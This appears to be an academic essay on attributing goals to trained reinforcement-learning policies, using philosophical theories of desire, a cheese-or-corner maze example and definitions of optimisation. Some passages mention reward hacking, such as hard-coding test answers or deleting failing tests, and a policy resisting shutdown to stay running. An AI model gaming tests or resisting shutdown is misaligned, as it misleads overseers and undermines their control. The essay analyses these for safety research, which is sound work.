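# Attributing goals to trained AI policies through functional accounts of desire

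## Trained policies, wants and the question of what fixes a goal

People often explain what an AI system does by saying what it wants. They say that a chess program wants to win, or that a coding assistant was trying to get the tests to pass. Among philosophers' theories of what makes such statements true of people and animals are functional accounts of desire, which identify a want by what it does, above all by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. These accounts don't require a system to be made of any particular material, so they seem to apply to machines too. But a trained AI system gets its behaviour from training, and nobody writes a goal into it at any stage. Philosophers, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have asked whether such a system has definite goals, and what about it would determine them.

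### How training makes a policy

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to probabilities over its next actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given h, the history of everything the system has seen and done so far. In current systems, a neural network usually implements the rule. The network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

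Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The network starts out acting more or less at random. Engineers write a reward function that scores what happens, say +1 when a simulated mouse reaches a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high score more probable in similar situations and those that led to a low score less probable. After many rounds, the mouse reliably finds the cheese.

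Engineers write a scoring rule, called the reward function, and a procedure for adjusting the network, and training produces a set of numbers that no one chose individually. The reward function typically plays no part once training ends, and the finished network turns observations into action probabilities in the same way whether or not anyone still calculates rewards. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cautions that an agent may not internalise its reward function as its goal, and Levine adds that it often does not, especially where conditions differ from those in training. Turner argues the point at length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), though other researchers dispute it.

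### Beliefs, wants and utilities

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action accordingly. A want, or desire, is a state that disposes its bearer to pursue plans it believes will bring about some outcome, and that outcome is the goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or do whatever else she believes will get her one.

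A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A glass that never falls is still fragile. Janet can have the disposition while she is asleep or wants something else more. A system can therefore have many dispositions that it has never shown in its behavior.

The functional role of a state consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it tends to produce. Functionalism holds that this role alone makes a state a belief or a want, and that a silicon system could have states with the same role (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several such accounts to language agents, which are AI systems built around a language model, and concludes that a wide range of these accounts allow the agents to have beliefs and desires. It makes an exception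 for psychofunctionalism, which takes the relevant roles from scientific psychology and may require a more human-like internal organisation.

No mental state produces behaviour on its own. The encyclopedia gives the example of Gene, who believes it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. An observer who sees only that he has no umbrella might conclude that he expects sunshine. Beliefs and wants have to be inferred together, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

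Decision theorists represent wants more compactly, with a utility function that assigns numbers to outcomes according to how strongly an agent prefers each. An agent with utility function u picks the policy with the highest expected u, given its own beliefs about how the world works. A utility function is different from a reward function, although both assign numbers and people often conflate them. Engineers can read the reward function in their own code, but a utility function is a description of the trained agent, and someone has to establish that it fits.

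### The cheese and the corner

Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse in mazes that it sees from above. The walls are laid out differently on every attempt, but the cheese is always in the top right corner. The mouse gets a reward of +1 for reaching the cheese. After long training, it takes a short route there in almost any maze of this kind. The goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner" both fit everything it has done.

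*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea of such a task to Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a working version in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their results are discussed later with the other experiments, since the imaginary mouse is enough to set out the problem.

More training of the same sort would not help. A second team of engineers might write a different reward function, one that gives +1 for standing on the top right square and ignores cheese. In every training maze that square is also the cheese square, so the two functions return the same number at every step of training. If both teams start from the same network and the same random choices, the algorithm makes the same adjustments for both and produces identical policies. The first team meant to train a cheese-seeker and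 the second a corner-seeker, but the reward function cannot be what makes the finished policy one rather than the other.

Turner makes the general point in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things as strongly as reaching that object. Langosco and colleagues expect the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns over others, to break such ties, often in favour of whatever is easier to learn.

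There are also more than two candidate goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) lists several for a similar mouse, which might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or to claim it now and eat it later, the whole cheese or only the protein in it. The paper's general version of the problem is to distinguish a goal described by n propositions from a goal described by those n and one more. There is also a counterpart to Gene's umbrella, since the mouse might want cheese and believe that cheese is always in the top right corner, which is false once conditions change. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal.

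### Hidden goal, no fact, or no goal

Someone who says "we cannot tell whether it wants the cheese or the corner" may be making any of three very different claims.

Underdetermination is the claim that the mouse has one of these goals but the evidence so far does not show which. Indeterminacy is the claim that no fact settles which goal it has, so even a perfectly informed observer would have nothing left to discover. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew this distinction for language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example, in which a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit every yes and no that the speaker gives afterwards, since wherever there is a rabbit there are attached parts of one. Quine concluded that there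 is no fact about which translation is right.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary situation in science, where several theories always fit the data and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that once a physicist settles on a theory of nature, the theory fixes the physical facts, but the choice between translations stays open even then. This distinction gives a test for the mouse's goal. Suppose someone knew every number in the network and everything the mouse would do in every possible maze. The goal is indeterminate if that knowledge would still leave open whether it is the cheese or the corner, and was merely underdetermined if that knowledge would settle the question.

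The tie in the training record therefore does not establish indeterminacy. A functional account attributes desires on the basis of dispositions, and the mouse already has some disposition about how to act in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even if nobody ever builds one. Quine's argument also depended on his view that there are no facts about meaning beyond observable behaviour. That premise is harder to take for granted with a neural network, since researchers can inspect what happens inside it. Whether the internal workings settle the question is contested.

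The mouse may also have no goal at all, only habits. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts-and-crosses players that play identically. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of stored moves. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player adapts, but the table player keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. The mouse might be closer to the table player. It may have learned only local responses, such as going up where the passage allows, otherwise right, and backing out of dead ends, with nothing in the network that represents cheese or the corner.

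Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the opposite view of such systems as a class. He argues that reinforcement learning produces genuine agents because it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help to bring about. On his account, supervised learning, in which a system learns to match examples, lacks this sensitivity and so does not produce genuine agents. This is a good reason not to dismiss every trained policy as a set of reflexes. It is weaker evidence about what this particular mouse has learned, since training that is sensitive to consequences could still produce a policy of stored turns.

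### Moving the cheese

If the mouse already has a definite goal that the training record failed to reveal, a few trials with the cheese moved to the bottom left and everything else unchanged should go a long way toward revealing it. A mouse that wants cheese will head for the bottom left, one that wants the corner will head for the top right, and either should keep pursuing the same target across many new layouts.

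To call the mouse's goal indeterminate is to claim that some choice between candidate goals stays open however many mazes one tries. The mouse might go to the cheese when it is close by and to the corner otherwise, so that "wants cheese but gives up easily" and "wants the corner but is easily distracted" describe it equally well. Real networks can behave in a similarly mixed way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports one that went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Mixed behaviour does not prove indeterminacy, however, because an animal or a machine may definitely want two things. A goal can also be indeterminate when behaviour is consistent. A mouse that always goes to the top right might want to be in the corner, or to be as far up and as far right as it can get. Testing it in an oddly shaped maze would distinguish those two goals,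 but finer candidates would then take their place.

Moving the cheese may not reveal that a mouse has only habits, because a habit of going up and right also ends in the top right corner. To expose the habit, an experimenter can also wall off the usual approaches, so that the only route to the corner starts down and to the left. A mouse that wants the corner and understands the maze takes the detour, while a mouse with stored turns runs into the new wall and stays there. In a similar test from Levine, a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater chills the room it used to keep warm.

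Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fail in new conditions. In a capability failure it does nothing sensible, while in goal misgeneralisation it acts competently but appears to pursue an unintended objective. Only goal misgeneralisation gives much reason to say the policy has a wrong goal. But a mouse stuck at the wall could still want the corner and simply be bad at mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this objection to purely behavioural definitions of goal-directedness, which can confuse being directed at a goal with being able to reach it.

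### What the attribution is for

"Cheese" and "corner" describe the policy's behavior in the training mazes equally well, but the choice between them matters because people attribute goals to predict what a system will do in situations where no one has tested it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of shutdown. The worry that an AI system would resist its operators' attempt to switch it off is a prediction about a new situation, and it assumes the system has a goal that shutdown would frustrate. Such predictions depend just as much on the system's beliefs. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with the goal of delivering pizza will still set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the address.

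A more current case is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motivations can produce the same hacking in training. Counting the hacks seen in training therefore does not show which motivation a system has. A system that seeks reward for its own sake would have an incentive to find new ways of getting it after release, some of them dangerous, while one with a collection of learned tricks would be unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently.

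A talk abstract for the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP2026 (2026) suggests that whether an AI agent is trustworthy seems to depend on which beliefs and desires one can correctly ascribe to it, and raises indeterminacy as an old challenge to such ascriptions. If the agent's goal is only underdetermined, better tests are worth developing. If the goal is indeterminate, there is no fact about which goal the agent really has, though its behaviour may still be predictable. If the agent has only habits, developers should predict its behaviour from a catalogue of those habits and their triggers.

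Philosophical argument comes first among the kinds of evidence, because no one can look for a want until it is clear what would count as one. Mathematical results then show how much of a goal could be inferred from behaviour even in principle, and behavioural measures quantify how well a goal predicts what a system does. Experiments on trained networks follow, including some that examine the networks' internals, and studies and incident reports on language models come last.

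## Wanting as a disposition to act on one's beliefs

According to the most widely held philosophical theory of desire, wanting is a disposition to act. This is also the easiest functional account to apply to a trained policy, because a policy consists of dispositions, including how it would act after histories that never occur. Philosophers arrived at the current versions of the theory by revising simpler ones, and some of the revisions added conditions that a policy may not meet.

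### From trying to believing

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting" is "trying to get". This would be too strict as a definition, because people can want something without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a mango but has run out and is not willing to go shopping.

Replacing trying with a disposition makes the definition of wanting too broad. On this definition, an organism wants a state of affairs p if it is disposed to act so as to bring p about. This correctly counts Janet as wanting a mango, since she would get one if it were less trouble. But it also counts a woman who stutters as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to act so as to stutter, even though she does not want to. It miscounts tics as wants for the same reason.

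Michael Smith (1987, 1994) defended a version that adds belief, on which to want p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. The stutterer no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because coming to believe that reading aloud in a hot room would make her stutter would not give her any new inclination to read aloud in hot rooms. Janet, however, does acquire some inclination to knock on a neighbour's door when she hears that he has mangoes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a desire's functional role, as Smith understands it, as a bunch of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs.

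Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) contains a slightly different formula, which Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, presents as part of Stalnaker's attempt to explain how physical beings can have beliefs and desires. An agent wants p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about in a world where its beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. Unlike Smith's version, this doesn't require the agent to believe that its action will lead to p. A dog that believes its bowl is in the kitchen and trots there can want food without thinking that trotting is a way to get fed. The formula also covers failed attempts. If Janet sets off for a shop that closed last year, she gets no mango, but her walk is still consistent with wanting one, because she would have got one if she had been right about the shop.

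### When wants compete

People don't act on everything they want. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) gives the example of Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche because she would enjoy driving fast and making her friends envious. She is disposed to buy one, but her desire to avoid financial ruin keeps her from ever acting on that disposition.

The action-based theorist can use such conflicts to define the strength of a want. One want is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent is disposed to act on it when she believes that the two require different actions and that she cannot satisfy both. Each condition has a counterpart in a maze. To find out whether a mouse that wants both the cheese and the corner wants the cheese more, an experimenter would put the two at opposite ends, equally far from the mouse, and end the trial when it reached either.

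A choice between outcomes shows only how the agent ranks them. Decision theorists such as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a large enough set of preferences also determines how strong each preference is, if the agent is minimally rational. The usual method uses gambles and assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

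However, the strength of a want does not always match a person's readiness to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well, and who is readier to help her when awake and cheerful than when sleepy or low. Tiredness more plausibly changes how much the want affects his behaviour than how strong it is. Holistic theories accommodate this more easily, because they identify a want by a set of typical effects on action, feeling, judgement and attention, none of which is essential. An action-based theorist has to specify normal conditions for measuring strength, and it is not obvious which conditions are normal for an artificial system.

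### Why belief and want come as a pair

Stalnaker called belief and desire "correlative dispositional states" and defined each in terms of the other. On his definition, someone believes p if the actions she is disposed to take would tend to get her what she wants, provided that p and the rest of her beliefs were true. He links the two states because, as with Gene and his umbrella, neither a belief nor a want produces behaviour by itself. An observer can therefore often explain the same behaviour by attributing different beliefs along with different wants, a difficulty that a later section discusses.

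Smith distinguished beliefs from wants by how they respond to evidence. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that p is false, while a want that p tends to persist and to dispose its holder to make p true. For example, when Janet sees that her fridge is empty, she stops believing that she has a mango but still wants one.

Stalnaker explained what beliefs are about by their causes. As Stanley describes the account, someone who believes p is in a particular state. Under optimal conditions, she would be in that state only if p were true, and p or something that entails it would be the cause. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in the same sense. If causes determine what a person's beliefs are about, an observer can use her beliefs and behaviour to infer what she wants.

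Suppose that some pattern of activity in the mouse's network occurs in training only when the cheese is on a certain square. In those mazes that square is also the corner, so the "only if" part of Stalnaker's condition fits cheese and corner equally. The "because" part can distinguish them. If erasing the cheese from the image removes the pattern and redrawing the corner does not, the cheese was the cause. That would be evidence that the mouse registers cheese, but it would not yet show that the mouse wants it, since a mouse might keep track of cheese as a landmark.

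Stalnaker's view also makes some apparently rival goals the same goal. He held that the content of a belief or want is just a division of the ways the world might be, so two descriptions that are true in exactly the same possible situations describe one goal. "Reach the cheese" and "reach some undetached part of the cheese" would therefore be the same goal. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner remain different goals, because the cheese could be somewhere else in the maze. As Stanley explains, a serious drawback of the view is that it implies there is only one mathematical truth, which everyone knows because everyone knows that 0 = 0.

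### Counterexamples

Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double fault, missing both his attempts and losing the point. Because of nerves, the belief itself may dispose him to serve that way. He is then disposed to do something he believes will produce a double fault, even though he very much wants to avoid one.

A defender of Smith's formula can point to the word "whatever", since a want to double-fault would incline the player toward every way of faulting that he believed would work. He is drawn to only one, and has no inclination to tap both serves gently into the net, although he knows that this would work too. This reply would fail for a player so nervous that every way of faulting he thought of became tempting. To handle that case, some philosophers turn to theories that define a want by its function, meaning what it is for and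 not merely what it causes. On these theories, a belief about double faults is not a want to commit them, even if it causes them, because bringing them about is not its function.

Warren Quinn's 1993 example is harder to dismiss. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this behaviour is not a reflex, since he will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it and stay out if he believes they are wired with explosives. He therefore satisfies action-based accounts of desire, yet many readers find it strange to say that he wants the radios on.

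Quinn was sure that the radio man's state gave him no reason to turn on radios, but unsure whether it was a desire. Smithies and Weiss deny that it is one. In their view, desires as we ordinarily understand them both move people to act and give them reasons to act, so a state that only moves people to act is not a desire. They think the radio man lacks any disposition to feel attracted to turning on radios. Smith himself, returning to the case in 2011, said that the man lacks the disposition to like the world being the way he is disposed to make it.

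An action-based theorist can reply that the radio man has a desire, and that some desires give no reasons. The disagreement is then partly about how widely to use the word "desire". Smithies and Weiss accept that there is a broader class of motivational states that combine with representations to produce behaviour in both conscious and unconscious creatures. This broader class is enough for predicting what a policy will do, but not for determining whether the policy has any reason to do it.

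Other wants seem to have no corresponding action. People apparently want never to have been born, or want pi to be rational. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, discusses wants about the past, far-off places and the makeup of the universe. One reply is that these are wishes, not wants. Another is that the person would act if she could, but Milligan objects that if a disposition's triggering conditions can be that broad, it will always make sense to say that someone with a desire has one, which would make the theory trivially true.

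A more awkward case is the parent who wants her daughter to pass an exam on her own. If wanting is being disposed to act, the parent seems disposed to help, which would prevent what she wants. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that there is no conflict once we look closely at the content of such desires, the contexts in which people ascribe them, and what the theory claims. Giving her daughter the answers would not bring about an unaided pass, so the theory predicts that the parent will not be disposed to do that, but will keep out of the way and perhaps stop an older brother from helping.

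A policy's wants about things it cannot influence make no difference to what it does. Suppose its utility function is a sum, u = u₁ + u₂, where u₁ depends only on things its actions can affect and u₂ only on things they cannot. The expected value of u₂ is the same under every policy, so u₂ never changes which policy has the highest expected utility. No behaviour could therefore be evidence for such a want, and an action-based theorist loses no predictions by leaving it out.

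The last objection, from philosophers such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, is that Smith's formula fails to distinguish desires from judgements about what is good or obligatory. They hold that such a judgement can move someone to act without any earlier desire. For example, a father goes to a school meeting because he judges that he ought to. He is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him there, so by Smith's formula he wants to go, even if he dreads it.

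Smith used a broader term, "pro-attitude", which he took from Donald Davidson, to answer a similar worry about hopes and wishes. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that this move can go too far, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, it is trivial that every action has a desire behind it. David Lewis argued more technically against the thesis that a rational person is motivated to make p true to the extent that she believes p is good. He showed that the thesis leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory, because belief and motivation should change in different ways as evidence comes in. Several philosophers have since reformulated the thesis to avoid his result, and others doubt that decision theory formalises the right things. Lewis's argument still suggests what to look for in a policy. If a judgement about what is good drives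 the policy's behaviour, evidence that the thing is not good should change that behaviour, whereas a basic want, one that does not rest on any further belief or want, should persist despite the evidence.

### Milk, but not spoiled milk

Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that an ordinary phrase like "to drink milk" usually does not give the exact conditions under which a want is satisfied. So far we have used p for whatever the agent wants, as if such phrases did give those conditions. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing prevents her from getting to the refrigerator, but she does not drink the milk.

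Grant and Phillips-Brown start from the principle that agents are disposed to satisfy their desires. If Millie had a desire that any drink of milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk. She believes that drinking the spoiled milk would have that result, but she is not disposed to drink it. So she has no desire that just any milk would satisfy, even though she does want to drink milk. They call desires like hers "ways-specific", because the desired outcome satisfies them only when it comes about in certain ways.

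Millie differs from Portia, who sees something attractive in the Porsche, because the spoiled milk is sour and clumped and has nothing that Millie likes about milk. This counts against the reply that Millie is disposed to drink it but wants even more not to be sick. The reply also fails for Trina, who wants a tree planted in her backyard by the end of the day to block her view of a neighbour's full-size copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She believes that the only trees available are bonsais. She makes no effort to have one planted, and she would not care either way if someone offered to plant one for free. Unlike Portia, Trina has no competing want that could be stopping her from acting on a disposition to get a tree planted.

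Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie wants milk as well as fresh milk, so she isn't speaking loosely when she says she wants milk. They compare her with two people who say they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits and has to take the claim back when someone presses her. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so he has nothing to take back, though he could have been more informative by naming the district. Like Yannick's claim, Millie's report that she wants milk is true but incomplete.

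If they are right, Smith's and Stalnaker's formulas need amending. Both treat wanting p as a disposition to pursue p, but Millie wants to drink milk and is not disposed to drink the only milk she believes she can get. Wanting can still be linked to a disposition if p is replaced by the exact conditions that would satisfy the desire. But the amended principle can't be used to predict what someone will do from an everyday report of what they want and a belief they hold. Someone who knew only that Millie wants milk and believes all of it is spoiled could not work out whether she would drink it.

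A short description of a policy's goal can leave out what its operators care most about. "It wants the tests to pass" may be true both of a coding assistant that would repair the program and of one that would delete the failing tests. Even when someone has found the full description of a goal, shortening it can make it false. As Grant and Phillips-Brown note, "I want to die quickly" does not imply "I want to die".

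Short phrases such as "wants cheese" are also hard to refute. If the mouse ignores cheese at the bottom left, someone can insist that it still wants cheese, just not in that position. The contrast between Portia and Trina suggests a check, which is to wall off the corner completely and leave the cheese within easy reach. If a stronger want for the corner overrode a want for this cheese, the mouse should now go to the cheese, just as Portia would buy the car if money were no object. If the mouse still ignores the cheese, even though it can reach cheese elsewhere in similar mazes, the want never covered cheese in that position, and "wants cheese" predicted the mouse's behavior poorly.

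### Feeling and attention

Some philosophers think the essential part of desire is feeling rather than action. On the simplest pleasure-based theory, to want p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Galen Strawson supports a theory of this kind by imagining the Weather Watchers, creatures who have thoughts and feelings but no disposition to do anything. It seems they could still want a sunny day. Smithies and Weiss also think feeling is essential to basic desires, but they appeal to attraction rather than pleasure, because a person can be attracted to the prospect of retirement and then find it dull.

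Both theories would require a policy to have feelings, and we cannot tell from its action probabilities whether it does. Smithies and Weiss think the motivational role of feeling could be exactly the same in an "affective zombie", a creature with no feelings, and a trained policy might be one. The +1 for reaching the cheese does not show that the mouse has feelings either, since it is a number in the training procedure and need not correspond to anything the mouse experiences.

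On Scanlon's attention-based account, a person wants p if her thoughts keep returning to p in a favourable light, so that considerations in favour of p insistently draw her attention. To want the cheese in this sense, the mouse would have to treat some things as counting in favour of getting it, which is a demanding condition for a maze-solving policy. Many neural networks contain a component called attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others, but a network can give weight to a patch of an image without treating it as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that desire also directs attention in simpler ways. For example, a football fan who wants her team to win notices any news that bears on the game. Researchers could look for something similar in a network by checking whether it processes information about the cheese more thoroughly than information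 that makes no difference to reaching it.

### The mouse, formula by formula

After training, the mouse takes short routes to the top right corner, where the cheese has always been. If trying means only heading towards a place and continuing until it arrives, the mouse is trying to get to both the cheese and the corner. If trying also involves having an aim, we can't use Anscombe's sign of wanting, which is trying to get, to decide what the mouse wants, because whether it has an aim is the question in dispute.

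The simple dispositional formula is the easiest to satisfy. In its training mazes, the mouse is disposed to act in ways that get it to the cheese, and also in ways that get it to the corner. Its policy also determines what it would do in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and an experimenter can test this without deciding whether the mouse believes anything. But a mouse that had only stored a sequence of turns would satisfy the formula equally well, much as the stutterer did.

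Smith's formula requires the mouse to believe that a passage leads to the cheese. The mouse receives an image of the whole maze, so it has this information, but a thermometer also receives information and people don't credit it with beliefs. Better evidence would be a state that changes when the walls change, alters the route accordingly, and would guide the mouse equally well to another target. Success at detours is evidence for such a state but does not prove that it exists.

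On Smith's test, a belief should give way to a perception that contradicts it, while a want persists and keeps driving behavior. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and only its internal activity changes from one image to the next. Suppose the weights encode something like "the cheese is in the top right", and the mouse keeps heading there even when the image plainly shows the cheese somewhere else. The encoded state then behaves like a want, which is some reason to say that the mouse wants to reach the corner rather than that it wants cheese and is mistaken about where it is. This reason is not decisive, because people also have stubborn beliefs that survive contrary evidence.

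Stalnaker's formula does not require the mouse to have beliefs about means, but it does require some beliefs, because they determine the world in which we judge where its actions would lead. If the mouse represents the walls correctly and believes the cheese is in the corner, its route would get it the cheese in a world where those beliefs are true. If the mouse has no beliefs, the clause about a world where its beliefs are true excludes nothing. The formula then reduces to the simple one, a disposition to act in ways that tend to bring p about, and p could be any outcome that the mouse's behaviour regularly produces.

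## Whether the outcomes a policy tends to bring about are its goals

Some theorists deliberately leave out belief and propose that a system's goals are the outcomes it reliably reaches from many starting points and despite obstacles. An observer could then find out what the mouse wants by watching where it ends up, without deciding whether a neural network believes anything. The proposal also avoids an old worry about purposes, that a future result would have to cause the behaviour leading up to it.

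### Four versions

Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, defended the version that philosophers discuss most. According to Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel counts behaviour as plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. The behaviour is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. For example, the water content of a mammal's blood stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys and muscles change how fast they remove or release water whenever the level drifts.

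Charles Taylor and Larry Wright asked why a behaviour occurs as well as what it brings about. According to Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, their condition is that B occurs for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to do so. This condition seems to suit trained systems. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* finds that Wright's analysis agrees with the claim that some behaviour learned through reward is goal-directed, and reinforcement learning strengthens the mouse's turns because similar turns led to reward.

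Ruth Millikan argued that the second clause makes sense only if it refers to the past, meaning that B occurs now because earlier instances of B tended to bring G about. Her reading gives the mouse a definite goal, but it also implies that the identical networks produced by the two teams of engineers would have different goals, since one team rewarded the turns for leading to cheese and the other for leading to the corner. Nothing either mouse did would reveal the difference. Koons prefers a definition that depends only on a system's present organisation and on general facts about causes. He objects that on Millikan's account the sightless eyes of cave fish still have the function of seeing.

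Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and still does so when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². At each step it replaces x with x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2). If someone changes x to 3 halfway through, the following steps bring it back to about 1.414. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, which is too broad, since a negative x converges to −1.414 and an x of 0 never changes.

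Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting positions and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. Soares expects such wanting to come with competence at long projects, because these projects keep running into obstacles and only a system that keeps correcting its course towards some target will finish them. He doesn't expect that target to be the one its developers trained for.

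### Marbles, bottle caps and livers

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests. It rolls to the bottom from wherever on the side it is released, and it rolls back after a nudge. To exclude such cases, Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another, and Bedau tries out several readings of this requirement.

If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables of any sort, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature qualifies. If it needs two independent forces that restore the state, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent excludes most real cases, because goal-directed systems match the correction to the disturbance.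 Nagel's last version made an exception for any match that the system's own structure produces, as when a governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed until someone disconnects it. But this exception also admits a marble in a bowl, because the bowl's structure returns the marble until someone smashes the bowl.

Flint counts the marble as a weak case of optimisation. A barrier on the slope would stop the marble, whereas a robot tasked with getting it to the bottom would lift it over, and Flint treats this difference as one of degree. *Defining optimization* calls simple cases like the marble "boring" optimisation, because people care about optimisation when it is surprising or impressive. It is reasonable to define optimisation this broadly, but meeting the definition doesn't show that the mouse has a goal, since Flint himself counts a growing tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed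 agent.

Wright's condition also has counterexamples. Ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, and the open crack lets the ice stay. The ice is therefore there partly because it keeps the crack open, though nobody thinks that is its purpose. Koons responds by requiring that a thing's functions largely support one another, and that things of its kind exist partly because of this harmony. These requirements suit an organism much better than a network that has learned one task.

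Under other definitions, a system optimises for an outcome to the extent that the outcome does much better than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan objects in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that a bottle cap would then be optimising for water staying in the bottle, and his liver would be optimising for his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap as an optimiser because water that has already escaped does not go back in, so there is no larger basin from which the system moves to a smaller target. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. A person earning money forms an optimising system together with the economy, but there need not be an answer to which part does the optimising, just as there is none to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

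A policy is only one part of a system, and its operators want to know about that part. Suppose a maze has one-way doors that all lead towards the top right corner. Even a mouse that moves at random ends up there because of the doors, and the mouse and maze together satisfy Flint's definition with the corner as the target. Swapping in a random policy would show that the doors make the outcome reliable, so this comparison is still a useful check, although Filan rejects it as a definition.

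### Side effects, means and finer descriptions

A mouse that reliably reaches the cheese also reliably leaves its starting square, warms the processor, raises a score from 0 to 1 and crosses a square next to the cheese. If the outcomes a policy reliably brings about are its goals, all of these are its goals.

Testing each outcome separately for persistence rules out many side effects as goals. When someone cools the processor, for example, the mouse does nothing to warm it up again. Wright described a natural case in plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that light guides this movement, and Wright took its goal to be constant light and its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the benefit is more likely to be something such as avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's goal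 can differ from a benefit that usually accompanies it.

Means are harder to separate from ends, because a system will work to secure its means too. If a closed door blocks the square next to the cheese, a capable mouse will open the door, so its behaviour is persistent with respect to reaching that square, even though the square is only a means to the cheese. Okasha points out that picking one effect in a causal chain as "the" function depends partly on a convention about how to divide the chain, and suspects that the same is true of "the" goal.

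Convention does not settle everything, because an experimenter can sometimes break the chain. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson described a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Dickinson also required the animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, a requirement that Okasha and others consider too strict. Our mouse cannot take either test, because its weights no longer change and it cannot learn that cheese has turned bad.

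The same difficulty arises with preconditions, such as the system's continuing to run. A policy that protected its power supply in order to finish a task would be persistent about staying on, so an outcome-based definition would count staying on as another of its goals. It would do the same for a policy that wanted to stay on for its own sake. The two policies might behave alike until the task was finished, when only the second would still have a reason to resist being switched off.

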